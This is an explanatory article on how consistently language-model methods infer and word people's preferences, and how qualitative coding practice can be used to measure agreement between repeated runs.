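# Measuring agreement and reliability of machine-inferred descriptions of human preferences

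## How language models put a person's preferences into words

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can read evidence about a person and write a sentence in ordinary language about what that person seems to prefer, for example "prefers short replies". Such a sentence is an inferred preference statement. The evidence is mostly people's behavior rather than their descriptions of themselves, such as picking one chatbot reply over another, correcting a draft, or writing an email in their own style. Since 2024, several research groups have published methods for turning this evidence into preference statements. The statements are appealing largely because they are easy to read. But the same method can produce different statements when applied twice to the same evidence, and judging how much they differ takes some care.

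### One user and two runs

In a hypothetical example, a user picks one reply from each of ten pairs of chatbot replies. Each choice is a pairwise comparison, meaning a record of which of two options someone picked. A language model reads the ten comparisons and writes three statements about the user. An analyst then repeats the procedure with the same model and comparisons.

| Run A | Run B |
|---|---|
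| prefers short replies | prefers replies without filler |
| prefers replies that cite sources | prefers replies that cite sources |
| dislikes emojis | prefers a formal tone |

How many of the three statements the runs share depends on a matching rule that nobody has stated yet. Only one statement matches word for word. A reader who takes "short" and "without filler" to mean the same thing will count two, although a long reply can be free of filler. One could even argue for three, since formal replies rarely contain emojis, but plenty of people would welcome a casual reply without them.

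Researchers who analyse interviews face the same difficulty when two of them read one transcript, and their terms are useful here. A code is a label with a definition that can be assigned to pieces of evidence; "prefers short replies" becomes a code once somebody writes down what counts as short. A codebook lists the codes with their definitions, rules for inclusion and exclusion, and examples. A coder is a person or a model run that assigns the codes, and a run is one complete execution of the same procedure with the same model and inputs. Run A and Run B therefore count as two coders, even though they used the same model. Neither run produced a codebook; each gave only three sentences, without definitions, rules or examples.

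Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which a description is true of the person or data it describes. Both runs produced the statement that the user likes sources, so it looks reliable, but it could still be false. Perhaps the user chose the more detailed reply each time, and those replies happened to include citations.

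The example is invented but plausible. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) applied their method to two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbot replies. One user had made nine choices and the other twelve. The researchers repeated the procedure with six random seeds (a seed is the number that starts a program's random draws), and each run returned three statements. The paper prints the best, middling and worst runs for each user, ranked by how well they reproduced the user's choices. One user's printed runs all contain "avoids abrupt or incomplete endings", and two of the three contain "concludes the story more definitively". The other user's printed runs have no sentence in common. The middling run has "explains the joke's wordplay clearly" and the worst has "directly explains the pun in the joke", which are surely the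 same preference. The best run includes a preference for replies without anachronisms and the middling run includes one for an accurate timeline of The Beatles, which may or may not be the same preference. Only the best run includes a preference for context about the word "plagiarism".

### Who relies on these statements

Some people use these methods to audit feedback data. They want to know what the votes reward in the large collections of pairwise comparisons that companies use to train and rank chatbots. Findeis and colleagues tested candidate statements on about 13,000 comparisons to look for biases such as a preference for overlong replies. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that visitors to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) tended to vote against replies that refused a request, often in favour of toxic content. An auditor who runs such a method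 once gets only one of several possible lists, which may omit a harmful pattern by chance. Findeis and colleagues warn that a list with no harmful patterns doesn't prove that the data has none.

Builders of personal assistants use the statements as instructions. They put a statement in the prompt of the model that writes the assistant's next email, so rewording the statement can change the email. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, favor this approach because retraining a model for every user is expensive and may invalidate the safety testing done before release, whereas adding a sentence to the prompt leaves the model unchanged.

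Some users want to read and correct what a system infers about them. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents an interface where people can see the model's inferences after each choice and delete or change them. If the descriptions are unstable, these users may have to repeat their corrections. Someone who deletes "prefers short replies" on Monday may find "prefers replies without filler" on Tuesday.

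How much of this instability a method produces depends on how it is built. In all the methods below, a language model normally picks each next word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different text. Always choosing the most likely word removes most of that variation. Switching to another model changes the distribution.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Inverse constitutional AI reverses constitutional AI, a technique in which developers give a model a written list of principles, the constitution, and have it judge replies by them. The inverse problem starts from the judgements and looks for the principles. Findeis and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the list of at most n plain-language principles that gives the highest agreement between the original choices and the choices a model makes when it follows the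 list. Nobody can search all possible lists, so they approximate the answer in five steps.

1. Generation. The model sees one comparison at a time, with the chosen and the rejected reply marked, and lists rules that might explain the choice. Each rule has at most ten words and begins "Select the response that". By default the model does this twice per comparison, with two different prompts, one of which asks for bad traits, because a single prompt gave too narrow a range of rules in early trials. The output here depends on the draw of words, on the model and on the prompt. For the two Chatbot Arena users the researchers used one prompt that insisted on rules specific to the replies shown, which probably explains why The Beatles and plagiarism turned up.

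2. Clustering. A second model converts each rule into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The k-means algorithm then sorts the rules into k groups around k centres. K-means usually starts from randomly placed centres, so two runs can draw the borders between groups differently even when the rules are the same. The embedding model matters too, and so does k, which the analyst sets.

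3. Subsampling. The program keeps one rule from each group, picked at random, and discards the rest.

4. Testing. A language model reads each comparison again, together with the surviving rules, and reports for every rule whether it favours reply A, reply B or neither. The resulting list of choices is the rule's vote vector. To save money the model judges several rules in one prompt, and Findeis and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that one answer in such a batch can pull on the next. Which rules share a prompt, and in what order, may therefore shift votes. So may the order of the two replies, since models tend to favour whichever comes first.

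5. Filtering. The program scores each rule by the number of choices it got right minus the number it got wrong. It drops rules that do not help, and by default also rules that applied to fewer than 10% of the comparisons. The top n make up the constitution. An optional last round of clustering removes near-duplicates from the top of the ranking.

Randomness is most obvious at the subsampling step. Suppose the ten invented choices yield a group of five rules about length, three asking for short replies and two for replies without filler. If two runs both form this group and each keep one rule at random, they will keep differently worded rules 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). That alone could account for the first row of the table above.

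The last row could come from the vote. Suppose "dislikes emojis" is right on five choices, wrong on one and doesn't apply to the other four, for a score of 4, while "prefers a formal tone" is right on six and wrong on three, for a score of 3. If there is only one place left, the system keeps the emoji rule. But if the model's verdict on a single pair flips from right to wrong, the emoji rule's score falls to 2 and the system keeps the formal-tone rule instead. Such a flip would hardly matter with thousands of comparisons, but with ten it decides what the system records about the user. The 10% threshold gives no protection at this scale either, since a rule meets it by applying to one choice in ten.

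Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, raise a different objection to the random pick. Later steps select among the rules from the first step but never change them. Many of these rules fit a single comparison too closely, and a random pick may let one of them represent a whole group. Their own trial runs, for example, produced a rule about the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They rewrote the generation prompt to ask for more general rules and replaced the random pick with the rule closest to the centre of its group. This makes the choice within a given group repeatable, but the groups still depend on where k-means starts.

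A second version of their method gives the generating model three comparisons from the same cluster in a single prompt. To form the clusters, it embeds the difference between the two replies in each comparison with three models (for content, style and sentiment). Each rule now has to cover three choices, which should discourage rules about a detail found in only one comparison, such as hot sauce. However, the rules now also depend on which comparisons are grouped together.

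No repair will remove all of the variation between runs. Findeis and colleagues point out that quite different constitutions can reproduce the same choices equally well, so two runs that disagree need not contain an error. Many different sets of three statements can fit the same ten choices. Checking the finished constitution also introduces some chance, because a model decides the comparisons again with the constitution in its prompt and an instruction to choose at random wherever no rule applies. Reconstruction accuracy, the share of the person's actual choices that the model predicts this way, therefore varies a little between repetitions even when the constitution stays the same.

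### PROSE and its forerunner CIPHER

Users of writing assistants seldom choose between two drafts, but they do edit them, and these edits are another kind of evidence about their preferences. CIPHER, an algorithm by Gao and colleagues, infers preferences from the edits. For each new document, it finds the k earlier documents with the most similar embeddings, and a language model merges the preferences stored with them into one description. The assistant uses this description to write a draft, which the user then edits. If the edit is larger than a set tolerance, the language model writes a new preference to explain it. Otherwise, CIPHER stores the merged description with the new document.

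The history of the exchange therefore shapes the result. An early inference persists as long as it causes no large edits, and the first documents determine which preferences are stored for later ones. The assistant's own draft can also influence what is inferred from the user's edits. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a summary of an article on hot dogs. The assistant had wrongly inferred a liking for question-and-answer format and wrote its draft that way. The simulated user, another language model instructed to prefer a style for young children, made the language childlike but kept the questions. Anyone who infers preferences from the edited text will attribute to the user a liking for questions that came from the assistant's draft.

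Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' method, PROSE, keeps CIPHER's memory but learns from texts the user wrote unaided. When a new writing sample arrives, the program retrieves up to three relevant earlier samples, along with the preferences inferred from them, and a model condenses these into a starting description. The model then writes its own version of the text using that description, compares it with the user's version, and revises the description to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps until its text matches the user's, the description stops changing, or it reaches a maximum number of rounds (five in the experiments).

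The number of rounds matters because each round samples words twice, once for the draft and once for the revision. Each revision builds on the one before, so a small early difference between two runs has several chances to grow. In one example, the simulated writer's true preferences included the style of a tweet. The first description recommended emojis, the third advised limiting them, the fourth recommended them for emphasis, and the fifth recommended fewer.

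After the last round, a model breaks every description, both intermediate and final, into components such as "use hashtags" or "be concise". The combined set can therefore include advice both for and against emojis. In a consistency check, the model compares each component with each relevant writing sample and picks one of five verdicts, from "strongly confirms" (2) through "neutral" (0) to "strongly contradicts" (−2). The program averages the verdicts for each component and drops the component if the average falls below a threshold.

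Two models can easily produce different descriptions because of that threshold, which the researchers tuned separately for each model. Across the four models they tested, the values were 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If one of three samples somewhat confirms a component and the other two are neutral, the average is 0.33, so the component is kept at a threshold of 0.25 but dropped at 0.5 or 0.75. A component's wording can also affect whether it is kept. In one case, the check discarded "use rhetorical questions sparingly" because the writer used them more than sparingly, even though the writer did like rhetorical questions.

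Different models also write descriptions of different lengths. For the same simulated email writers, final descriptions averaged about 530 characters with GPT-4o and about 880 with Qwen2.5-72B. A longer description has room for more components, and if two runs produce different numbers of components, those components cannot all be matched one to one.

The order of a description's components matters even when everyone agrees on the components. While developing PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues at first sorted the components by length before the model condensed them. Performance was 11% lower on average than when they kept the model's original order. This result reflects the quality of the assistant's writing and doesn't directly compare two descriptions, but it shows that the order of a list of preferences affects what a model produces from it.

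### What's In My Human Feedback

Inverse Constitutional AI and PROSE both give a language model evidence of a person's preferences and ask for an explanation. WIMHF, a method by Movva and colleagues, first uses a statistical procedure to identify what needs to be explained, and only then shows the language model the choices.

The method first embeds both replies in every comparison and subtracts one embedding from the other. The resulting vector records how reply A differs from reply B, but in more than a thousand numbers that a human reader cannot interpret. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to compress each vector into 32 numbers, of which on average only four are non-zero, and to rebuild the original vector from them. Each of the 32 positions is a feature, and ideally it stands for one recognisable contrast. For example, an emoji feature would be positive when reply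 A has more emojis and negative when reply B does.

Next, a language model names each feature by reading five pairs, sampled from the 5% with the largest values for that feature, and describing what distinguishes the replies. It does this with five different samples per feature, producing five candidate names. To test a name, another model reads 300 other pairs on which the feature is active and judges which reply fits the name better. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these judgments and the feature's actual values. The name with the highest fidelity is kept, and the feature stays in the analysis only if the correlation is statistically significant. Across seven datasets, an average of about 20 of the 32 features met this condition.

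People's choices enter only now, in a logistic regression:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + β·z + γ·x)

The variable z is the value of the feature for a given pair, x is the difference in length between the replies, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient β gives the direction and strength of the preference. When z rises by one standard deviation, the odds that people choose reply A are multiplied by e to the power β. A clearly negative β for the emoji feature is reported as a dislike of emojis.

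Repeating this procedure can give different results. An autoencoder starts from random weights, so training it again may divide the differences into other features. The embedding model determines which differences the vectors contain. The sampling of pairs affects the names, though choosing the best of five reduces the effect. Using different models to name and test the features may also change the wording. A feature near the significance threshold may pass in one run and fail in the next, which can look to a reader like a change in the preference itself. Movva and colleagues repeated the procedure on one dataset with another seed, and separately with another embedding model, and report that most features had a close counterpart. The regression involves no randomness, so the same features and choices always give the same coefficients, regardless of the order of the comparisons.

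The analyst's choice of settings can matter as much as chance. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices among replies written to express diverse values, the autoencoder found 24 distinct, well-described contrasts with 32 features and 72 with 128. The length term affects the running example, because a regression that accounts for length leaves little for "prefers short replies" to explain. Movva and colleagues note that features resembling length appear when they remove the term. Two analysts could therefore disagree about the first statement in Run A because only one of them included the length term, even if nothing in the method were random.

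WIMHF needs far more than ten choices to train its autoencoder, so it describes whole datasets before it describes individuals. To describe one person, it keeps the features learned from everybody and estimates personal coefficients for a few of them. WIMHF did this for the preference for paragraphs over lists, using up to 16 conversations per person.

A stable feature can still misrepresent people's preferences. In Community Alignment, replies that stressed environmental sustainability did 34 percentage points worse. Three quarters of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the examples suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to what they had asked, not that they objected to it. "Dislikes sustainability" would therefore describe them poorly, even if new runs kept reproducing it.

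### Weights to Words

Wojtowicz and colleagues also fix their vocabulary before looking at anyone's choices, but they get it by asking a language model for reasons. Their five-stage pipeline starts with a collection of options in some domain, such as films or chatbot replies.

The method first draws pairs of options, some similar and others very different. Second, a language model writes a fixed number of reasons to choose one option in each pair and the same number to choose the other. These are the model's guesses at reasons someone might have, since no person has chosen between the options yet. Third, the model groups the pooled reasons in batches and condenses the largest themes into 10 or 15 named dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends. For chatbot replies, the dimensions included conciseness, structure, clarity and depth.

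The fourth stage scores every option on every dimension. The language model compares two options at a time, judging for example which reply is more concise, and may answer that the difference is negligible. A Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical tool for this purpose, converts these pairwise judgments into scores. In the fifth stage, a regression finds the direction in embedding space along which each dimension's scores rise, which gives the named dimension a vector that can be used in calculations.

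Only then does an individual appear. Each choice the person makes reduces to a short list of numbers u, one per dimension, which record how far the two options differ on it. The method looks for weights θ, one per dimension, that make the observed choices likely. It can also use the person's comments. After each choice the interface shows the three dimensions on which the options differed most, with a provisional reading such as "like" or "indifferent". Depending on the version, the person affirms or removes each reading, or moves it to another of five levels. The average of these responses forms a second set of weights, θ̄, and the final estimate minimises

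−Σ log σ(±u·θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

where the sign is plus if the person took the first option and minus if the second. The first term rewards weights that fit the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the procedure with about 450 people on moral dilemmas and as many on films. They did not run the version for chatbot replies on human participants.

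Nearly all the randomness comes from the five preparatory stages. The sample of pairs limits which reasons can come up, and the reasons also depend on the model and the words it happens to sample. How the reasons are batched may influence which themes merge, and the analyst chooses the number of dimensions. The comparisons in the fourth stage are susceptible to the well-known bias toward whichever option comes first. Once the dimensions are set, the estimate for a person has a single best solution if λ is above zero, and the order of the person's choices doesn't affect the calculation because it sums over them.

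Participants may leave a preselected "like" in place out of convenience, or take less care by the twentieth choice, and these responses affect θ̄. How much they count depends on μ. The live experiments on moral dilemmas set μ at 2.0, but later analysis nearly always favoured values between 0.01 and 1.0. The profiles participants saw therefore gave more weight to their comments than the researchers would now recommend.

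For the invented user, what agreement between two runs means depends on whether they use the same dimensions. If both runs use the same stored dimensions, they will produce the same profile from the same ten choices and comments, so their agreement is guaranteed and rather uninformative. If each run builds its own dimensions, run A may have one for emojis where run B has one for formality. Run A could then never report a liking for a formal tone, whatever the user chose.

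## Treating a preference statement as a qualitative code

Nobody can yet state how far the lists from Run A and Run B agree. Researchers who label interview transcripts have well-tested ways of measuring agreement between coders. Those methods carry over to preference statements if such a statement works as a code. The argument that it does rests on three premises:

1. Somebody can write a definition of the preference that a second coder can apply.
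2. A coder can assign the preference to identifiable pieces of evidence.
3. Coders who work independently from the same definition should then reach similar results.

If all three premises hold, low agreement points to a fault in the definition, the coder or the evidence. The first premise is fairly safe, the second needs some care, and one school of qualitative researchers rejects the third.

### What a full code contains

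"Prefers short replies" is only a label, though some definitions of a code require nothing more. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025) follow the methodologist Johnny Saldaña, who describes a code as often just a word or short phrase that captures the essence of a portion of data. Coders who have to agree with each other need more than a label. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight language models write codebooks for 668 workplace interviews. Each code had to include a label, a definition of one or two sentences, the content it covers, near-miss content it does not cover, and a short example. The prompt asked for definitions precise enough that a second coder could apply them without the author present.

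Here is the running example rewritten in that form:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | prefers short replies |
| Definition | When two replies both answer the question, the user tends to choose the one with clearly fewer words. |
| Inclusion | Both replies answer the question, and one has at least a quarter fewer words than the other. |
| Exclusion | The replies differ in filler, formality or layout but have similar length. One reply is wrong or breaks off. |
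| Example | The user asks how to boil an egg and picks a 40-word answer over a 200-word answer with the same instructions. |

The exclusion rule settles one of the earlier disputes by making "prefers replies without filler" a separate code. The threshold of a quarter is arbitrary. Another analyst could pick a tenth, and coders could apply either rule consistently.

One objection to the first premise is that making a definition more precise can move it away from what the person cares about. A user who likes short replies may really want to reach the answer quickly, in which case a long reply with the answer in its first line would do just as well. Counting words is easy to repeat but misses this. *Tied together like a woven hat*, a study of sobriety among Alaska Natives, addresses a similar concern about interviews, that insisting on very high agreement can reduce validity in exploratory work.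 The researchers therefore wanted a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.90 for 25 broad categories, but only 0.60 for 220 finer codes. An analyst of preferences could likewise accept less agreement on "prefers a warm tone" than on length, instead of defining warmth as the number of exclamation marks.

### Direction, strength and conditions

An interview code such as "workload" can mark just a topic, but a preference also has a direction. If Run A reports a preference for short replies and Run B reports one for long replies, the two runs would agree perfectly under a codebook with a single "length" code. Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this by using dimensions with two ends. Their privacy dimension for moral dilemmas runs from "public" to "private", and each end has a typical person and an example action. Writing out the opposite end also exposes ambiguities,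 since the opposite of "short" could be "long" or "thorough".

The strength of a preference is harder to determine. The five levels in their interface run from "skip" to "love", but the program preselects one from the options' scores, so after a single choice "love" mostly reflects how much the two films differed. It takes many choices to see how much the person cares. The analyst should also fix the levels in advance, because models differ in which codes they give levels to. For one set of interviews, Tamme and colleagues report that Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 gave ordered levels to 15 of its 16 codes, while DeepSeek v4-pro gave them to none of its 27.

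Most preferences also hold only under certain conditions. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard test for models, built around such preferences. It defines a context factor as a person, place, tool or activity that shapes what the user wants, and a contextual preference as what the user wants when that factor is present. In its opening example, a researcher wants a paper to stress classical methods when the co-author is Dr. Chen and computational methods when it is Dr. Park. A run based on the Chen conversations would produce "prefers classical methods", while a run based on the Park conversations would produce "prefers computational methods". Both statements would be correct if they included the co-author's name.

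The benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight earlier conversations and a new request. In a third of them, at least one earlier conversation shows the relevant preference, with no deliberate complication. Another third adds a conflicting preference from a different context, and the rest add an opposite preference that the user used to hold in the same context. The model has to infer what the user wants now. Kim and colleagues tested ten models in early 2025, and none exceeded 50% precision (the share of inferred details that belonged to the true preference) or 65% recall (the share of true details that the model found). Scores rose by roughly 20 to 30 points when the researchers supplied only the conversations that shared the relevant preference, so much of the difficulty lay in connecting a preference to the condition under which it applies. In a sample of 50 poor answers by DeepSeek-R1,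 86% took the preference from the wrong context. The models are now old and the users were simulated, so the scores are a weak guide to current systems. They do suggest that a code without a condition will lead to disagreements that rewording cannot resolve.

*PairPref* (2026) instead tests whether an assistant can recognize when a preference applies. Each pair keeps the preference and the request the same but changes the situation, so that an assistant should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other. Suppose our user asks about the side effects of a medicine, once out of curiosity and once just before taking it. The user may choose the longer reply the second time and still like short replies in general, so a coder should not count that choice as evidence against the preference.

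The code for short replies therefore also needs entries for direction, strength and conditions. Its direction is towards fewer words, and the opposite is "prefers long replies". The analyst might call the preference strong if the user picks the shorter reply in at least eight of ten eligible comparisons. The conditions entry might say that the preference applies to everyday questions, except where an omission could cause harm.

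### Choosing the unit

A unit is the piece of evidence that receives a code. Before any model coded the interviews, Tamme and colleagues divided them into 13,166 units, keeping answers of up to 80 words whole and splitting longer ones at sentence boundaries. If each model had divided the text itself, no one could have distinguished disagreements about meaning from disagreements about where a passage ends. *The Complexity of Procedural Fidelity in Precision Teaching*, an interview study of a teaching method, repeats a warning by the psychologists Cliodhna O'Connor and Helene Joffe that automated tools may penalise two coders whose selections differ by only one punctuation mark.

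Pairwise comparisons are already divided into units, which is an advantage over interviews. The analyst still has to choose the comparison, the conversation or the person as the unit of analysis. Comparisons are plentiful and each has a clear outcome. A conversation can contain evidence that no single turn does. For example, CUPID's simulated users revealed what they wanted gradually, in dialogues that averaged about six turns. The statement describes the person, but each person is only one unit, so an agreement study at this level needs many people.

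The choice can change the result considerably. Suppose two runs apply "prefers short replies" to the ten comparisons, which come from three conversations (comparisons 1–4, 5–8 and 9–10). A conversation supports the code if at least one of its comparisons does, and a person has the preference if more than half of the comparisons support it.

| Unit | First run finds support in | Second run finds support in | Agreement |
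|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Conversation | first and second | first and second | 3 of 3 |
| Person | the user | the user | 1 of 1 |

An analyst who chose the unit after seeing this table could report either 60% or 100%. Fixing the unit beforehand removes the temptation to choose the more convenient figure. The disagreement over comparisons 5 to 8 may not matter for an assistant that needs one sentence about the user, but someone who audits individual votes would want to know about it.

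The second premise is hardest to defend for preferences that exist only as a pattern across choices. A single comparison can't support "likes variety", because any one choice is consistent with it. An analyst could assign that code only to a person or a sequence of choices. The premise still holds, but different preferences may need different coding units, and studies should report agreement separately for preferences that can be coded from a single comparison and those that can't.

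### Creating codes and applying them

Qualitative researchers distinguish inductive coding, in which coders derive codes from the data, from deductive coding, in which they apply an existing list. Run A and Run B only created codes. The two runs might agree on all ten comparisons if both applied the full code above, but their lists don't show whether they would.

The interview experiment shows that a model can apply its codebook consistently even when other models write different codebooks from the same material. All eight models read the same 15 interviews on each theme, yet OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 15 codes per codebook and DeepSeek v4-pro averaged 25. On workload, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 distinguished overall sustainability, working hours, the causes of the load, protected time, and stress, while GPT-4.1 used only three codes, one of them for fragmentation and task switching. But when GPT-4.1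 applied its own codebooks three times, its Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each model wrote only one codebook per theme, so the experiment doesn't show how much a single model's codebooks vary from run to run. Runs can also agree on a code but apply it differently. Two runs could both write "prefers short replies" and then disagree on about half the comparisons because neither had defined "short".

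Preferences involve a further step. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) separates the model that discovers principles from the model that applies each one to a comparison, and separates both from whatever combines the resulting votes into a verdict. Its data also directly test the third premise. When one model applied the same principle to the same comparison in repeated runs, and found it applicable each time, it favoured the same reply in 80.5% of cases. The corresponding figure for two different models was 72.2%, and random choice would give 50%.

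That is modest support. The principles came from Inverse Constitutional AI and were short rules without inclusion or exclusion criteria, so fuller codes might do better. But when Clifford and colleagues filtered and reworded the principles to make them less ambiguous, agreement between models rose only to 73.0%. The premise also requires independence, which two runs of one model may lack because they share their training and can make the same mistake. For this reason, Tamme and colleagues do not accept agreement between runs as a substitute for independent validation.

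### Four hard cases

The statement "prefers short replies that cite sources" is hard to code when a user picks a short reply without sources over a long one with them. One coder will call the statement half right, another will call it wrong, and a third will call it inapplicable. The usual remedy is to split the statement into parts. In CUPID, a language model breaks each preference into an average of 2.9 checklist items, so a wish for numbered steps with a check after each section becomes several items. Splitting loses information when the parts depend on each other. For example, someone may welcome sources only if the reply stays short, in which case the code about sources should include brevity as a condition.

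A preference may hold only for programming questions. Suppose six of the ten comparisons concern programming, and the user picks the shorter reply in those six and the longer reply in the other four. The code "prefers shorter replies" is then right six times and wrong four times, and a run could easily drop it. If the code is limited to programming questions, it is right six times and doesn't apply to the rest. An analyst should be slightly suspicious of this better fit, because almost any choice that contradicts a code can be explained away by adding a condition, such as "on weekdays". A reasonable safeguard is to test the conditional code on comparisons that weren't used to write it. If all ten comparisons had concerned programming, the accurate entry would be that the user hasn't been observed asking about anything else.

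Preferences can also conflict. Suppose a user likes short replies and likes sources, but must choose between a short reply without sources and a long one with them. A coder should record that one code favours the first reply and the other favours the second. Two coders who both record this agree completely, even if they would predict different choices. A plain list of preferences doesn't specify which takes precedence, so that has to be settled in the combining step. Clifford and colleagues held the principles fixed and compared ways of combining them. A simple majority of the principles' votes agreed in only 73.4% of comparisons with the verdict of a language model that had read the whole list. Measuring agreement on final verdicts would therefore mix disagreements about the codes with disagreements about precedence. When an old preference conflicts with a new one, as in CUPID's third group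 of histories, dates in the conditions are enough to resolve the conflict.

The last case is indifference. If a user picks the shorter reply five times out of ten, that is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because someone who picks the shorter reply 70% of the time would still split ten choices evenly about one time in ten. Coders also need to distinguish indifference from other reasons for finding no preference. The two replies may have the same length. The user may have no view yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026), which simulates shoppers who form their preferences as they shop, notes that people may need to see examples before they realise what they need, and that nobody can hold a preference about the sleeve length of shoes. Or the model may have failed to return an answer, which Tamme and colleagues had to count as an uncoded unit. Clifford and colleagues put ties and irrelevant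 principles under one "not applicable" vote, which suits their purpose but would hide indifference in a codebook for preferences. Such a codebook should give each of these cases its own value. Asking the person, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, is probably the most reliable way to find out which applies.

### Labels and explanations

A deeper objection to this treatment is that a preference statement such as "prefers short replies" gives a reason for a choice, and that reason appears nowhere in the record. An ordinary code labels a passage, so anyone can check "long working hours" by reading the paragraph it was applied to. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Everyone assumes that small classes influenced the choice and that alphabetical order did not, although both fit it. Two coders who agree on small classes may only share that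 background assumption, and language models trained on similar text have many assumptions in common.

This objection is correct about what agreement can prove, but it is much weaker if coders receive a narrower task. They can be asked which reply is shorter, by the definition above, and whether the user chose it. Both answers are in the record, and coders can agree or disagree about them just as they do about a paragraph on working hours. The explanation comes afterwards, from the pattern across many comparisons, and several explanations may fit that pattern equally well. Ordinary codes also often go beyond what a text states. Braun and Clarke's *One size fits all?* describes coding that ranges from overt meaning to implicit or hidden meaning, and a code for unspoken resentment, for example, is also a hypothesis about someone's mind.

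### Whether coders should agree at all

Braun and Clarke mainly dispute the third premise. They divide thematic analysis, a group of methods for finding patterns of meaning across a set of texts, into three families. Coding-reliability approaches use a fixed codebook and several coders, and treat agreement as a mark of quality. Codebook approaches keep the structured list of codes but usually not the agreement score. Reflexive thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke developed, has no codebook. The researcher develops themes through long engagement with the material and draws on personal history to interpret it. They cite a study of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong in which one researcher, Ho, drew on memories of hiring such workers and of being a junior nurse. A second coder without those memories would see other things in the interviews, and forcing the two to agree would discard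 what Ho contributed. In this setting, Braun and Clarke call the demand for coding reliability "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless".

Their argument is sound for the research they describe, but it may not excuse disagreement between runs of a language model. In an open letter that both of them signed, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 researchers from 32 countries hold that reflexive analysis requires a subjective, positioned human being. Other qualitative researchers find the refusal too sweeping. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, fear that it will isolate their field. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the letter's concerns but wants to distinguish analysis led by AI from analysis led by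 people who use it. If the letter is right, however, nobody can defend Run A and Run B, which differ only through random draws, as two insightful readings of one user. The case is less clear with two different models, since their training may have given them something a little like different points of view.

O'Connor and Joffe, who published guidelines on intercoder reliability in 2020, reply in defense of the coding-reliability approach that checking agreement can make researchers more reflective because it gives them something specific to discuss. The precision-teaching study followed their advice. Two of its authors coded the same 22% of the transcripts and obtained 97.85% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.41. They used the scores to guide discussion and set no pass mark. This works well for human coders, but disagreement between two model runs has no such benefit unless a person reads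 the disagreements and changes the codebook.

A better way to settle the dispute is to ask who has to use the codes. *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding* argues that agreement statistics are appropriate if other people must be able to apply the codebook, but risk an "illusion of rigor" if only the team that wrote it ever will. Preference statements nearly always have outside users, because builders put them into assistants and auditors publish them. For these uses the coding-reliability tradition is right, and a statement that changes with the random seed is defective. Braun and Clarke are right about a researcher who interviews a dozen users to understand what brevity means to them, whether that is respect for their time or relief from being lectured. They would also have a point about people who edit their own profiles, since perfect agreement among a hundred runs is no reason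 to restore "prefers short replies" after someone has deleted it.

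## Deciding when two statements express the same preference

Calculating an agreement coefficient requires a table with a row for each item and a column for each coder. When coders apply a finished codebook, the rows are set before they start. Run A and Run B each produced their own statements, so an analyst first has to build the rows by deciding which statements in the two lists express the same preference.

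For the hypothetical user, that decision can move the result from one end of the scale to the other:

| Statements the analyst treats as the same | Shared preferences | Distinct preferences in the two lists | Share that both runs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two about sources | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Also "short" and "without filler" | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Also "dislikes emojis" and "formal tone" | 3 | 3 | 100% |

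Each extra match raises the number of shared preferences and lowers the total number of distinct ones, so the percentage rises quickly. A more sophisticated coefficient doesn't help, because it is calculated from the same rows.

With more than two runs, the analyst also needs a rule for grouping statements. "Prefers short replies" resembles "prefers replies without filler", which resembles "dislikes small talk", yet many people like both short replies and small talk. If a statement can join a group by matching any one member, all three statements can end up in the same group. The analyst can prevent this by requiring every pair in a group to match.

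### Identical wording

The simplest rule counts two statements as the same preference only if their words are identical, ignoring capitals and punctuation. It treats "prefers short replies" as different from "prefers replies without filler". It also treats "prefers short replies" as different from "prefers brief replies", which is its typical error. The rule seldom counts different preferences as the same, though "short" can mean different things in identical sentences from two runs. It gives a poor estimate of agreement between freely worded lists, but the result is a lower bound that is easy to compute and that any analyst can reproduce.

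### Embedding similarity above a threshold

The usual way to catch paraphrases is to convert both statements into embeddings a and b and compute their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which has a maximum of 1. The analyst picks an embedding model and a threshold, say 0.70, and counts any pair that scores above it as the same preference. This method is fast enough for thousands of pairs, but it can count opposite preferences as the same, which is its worst error.

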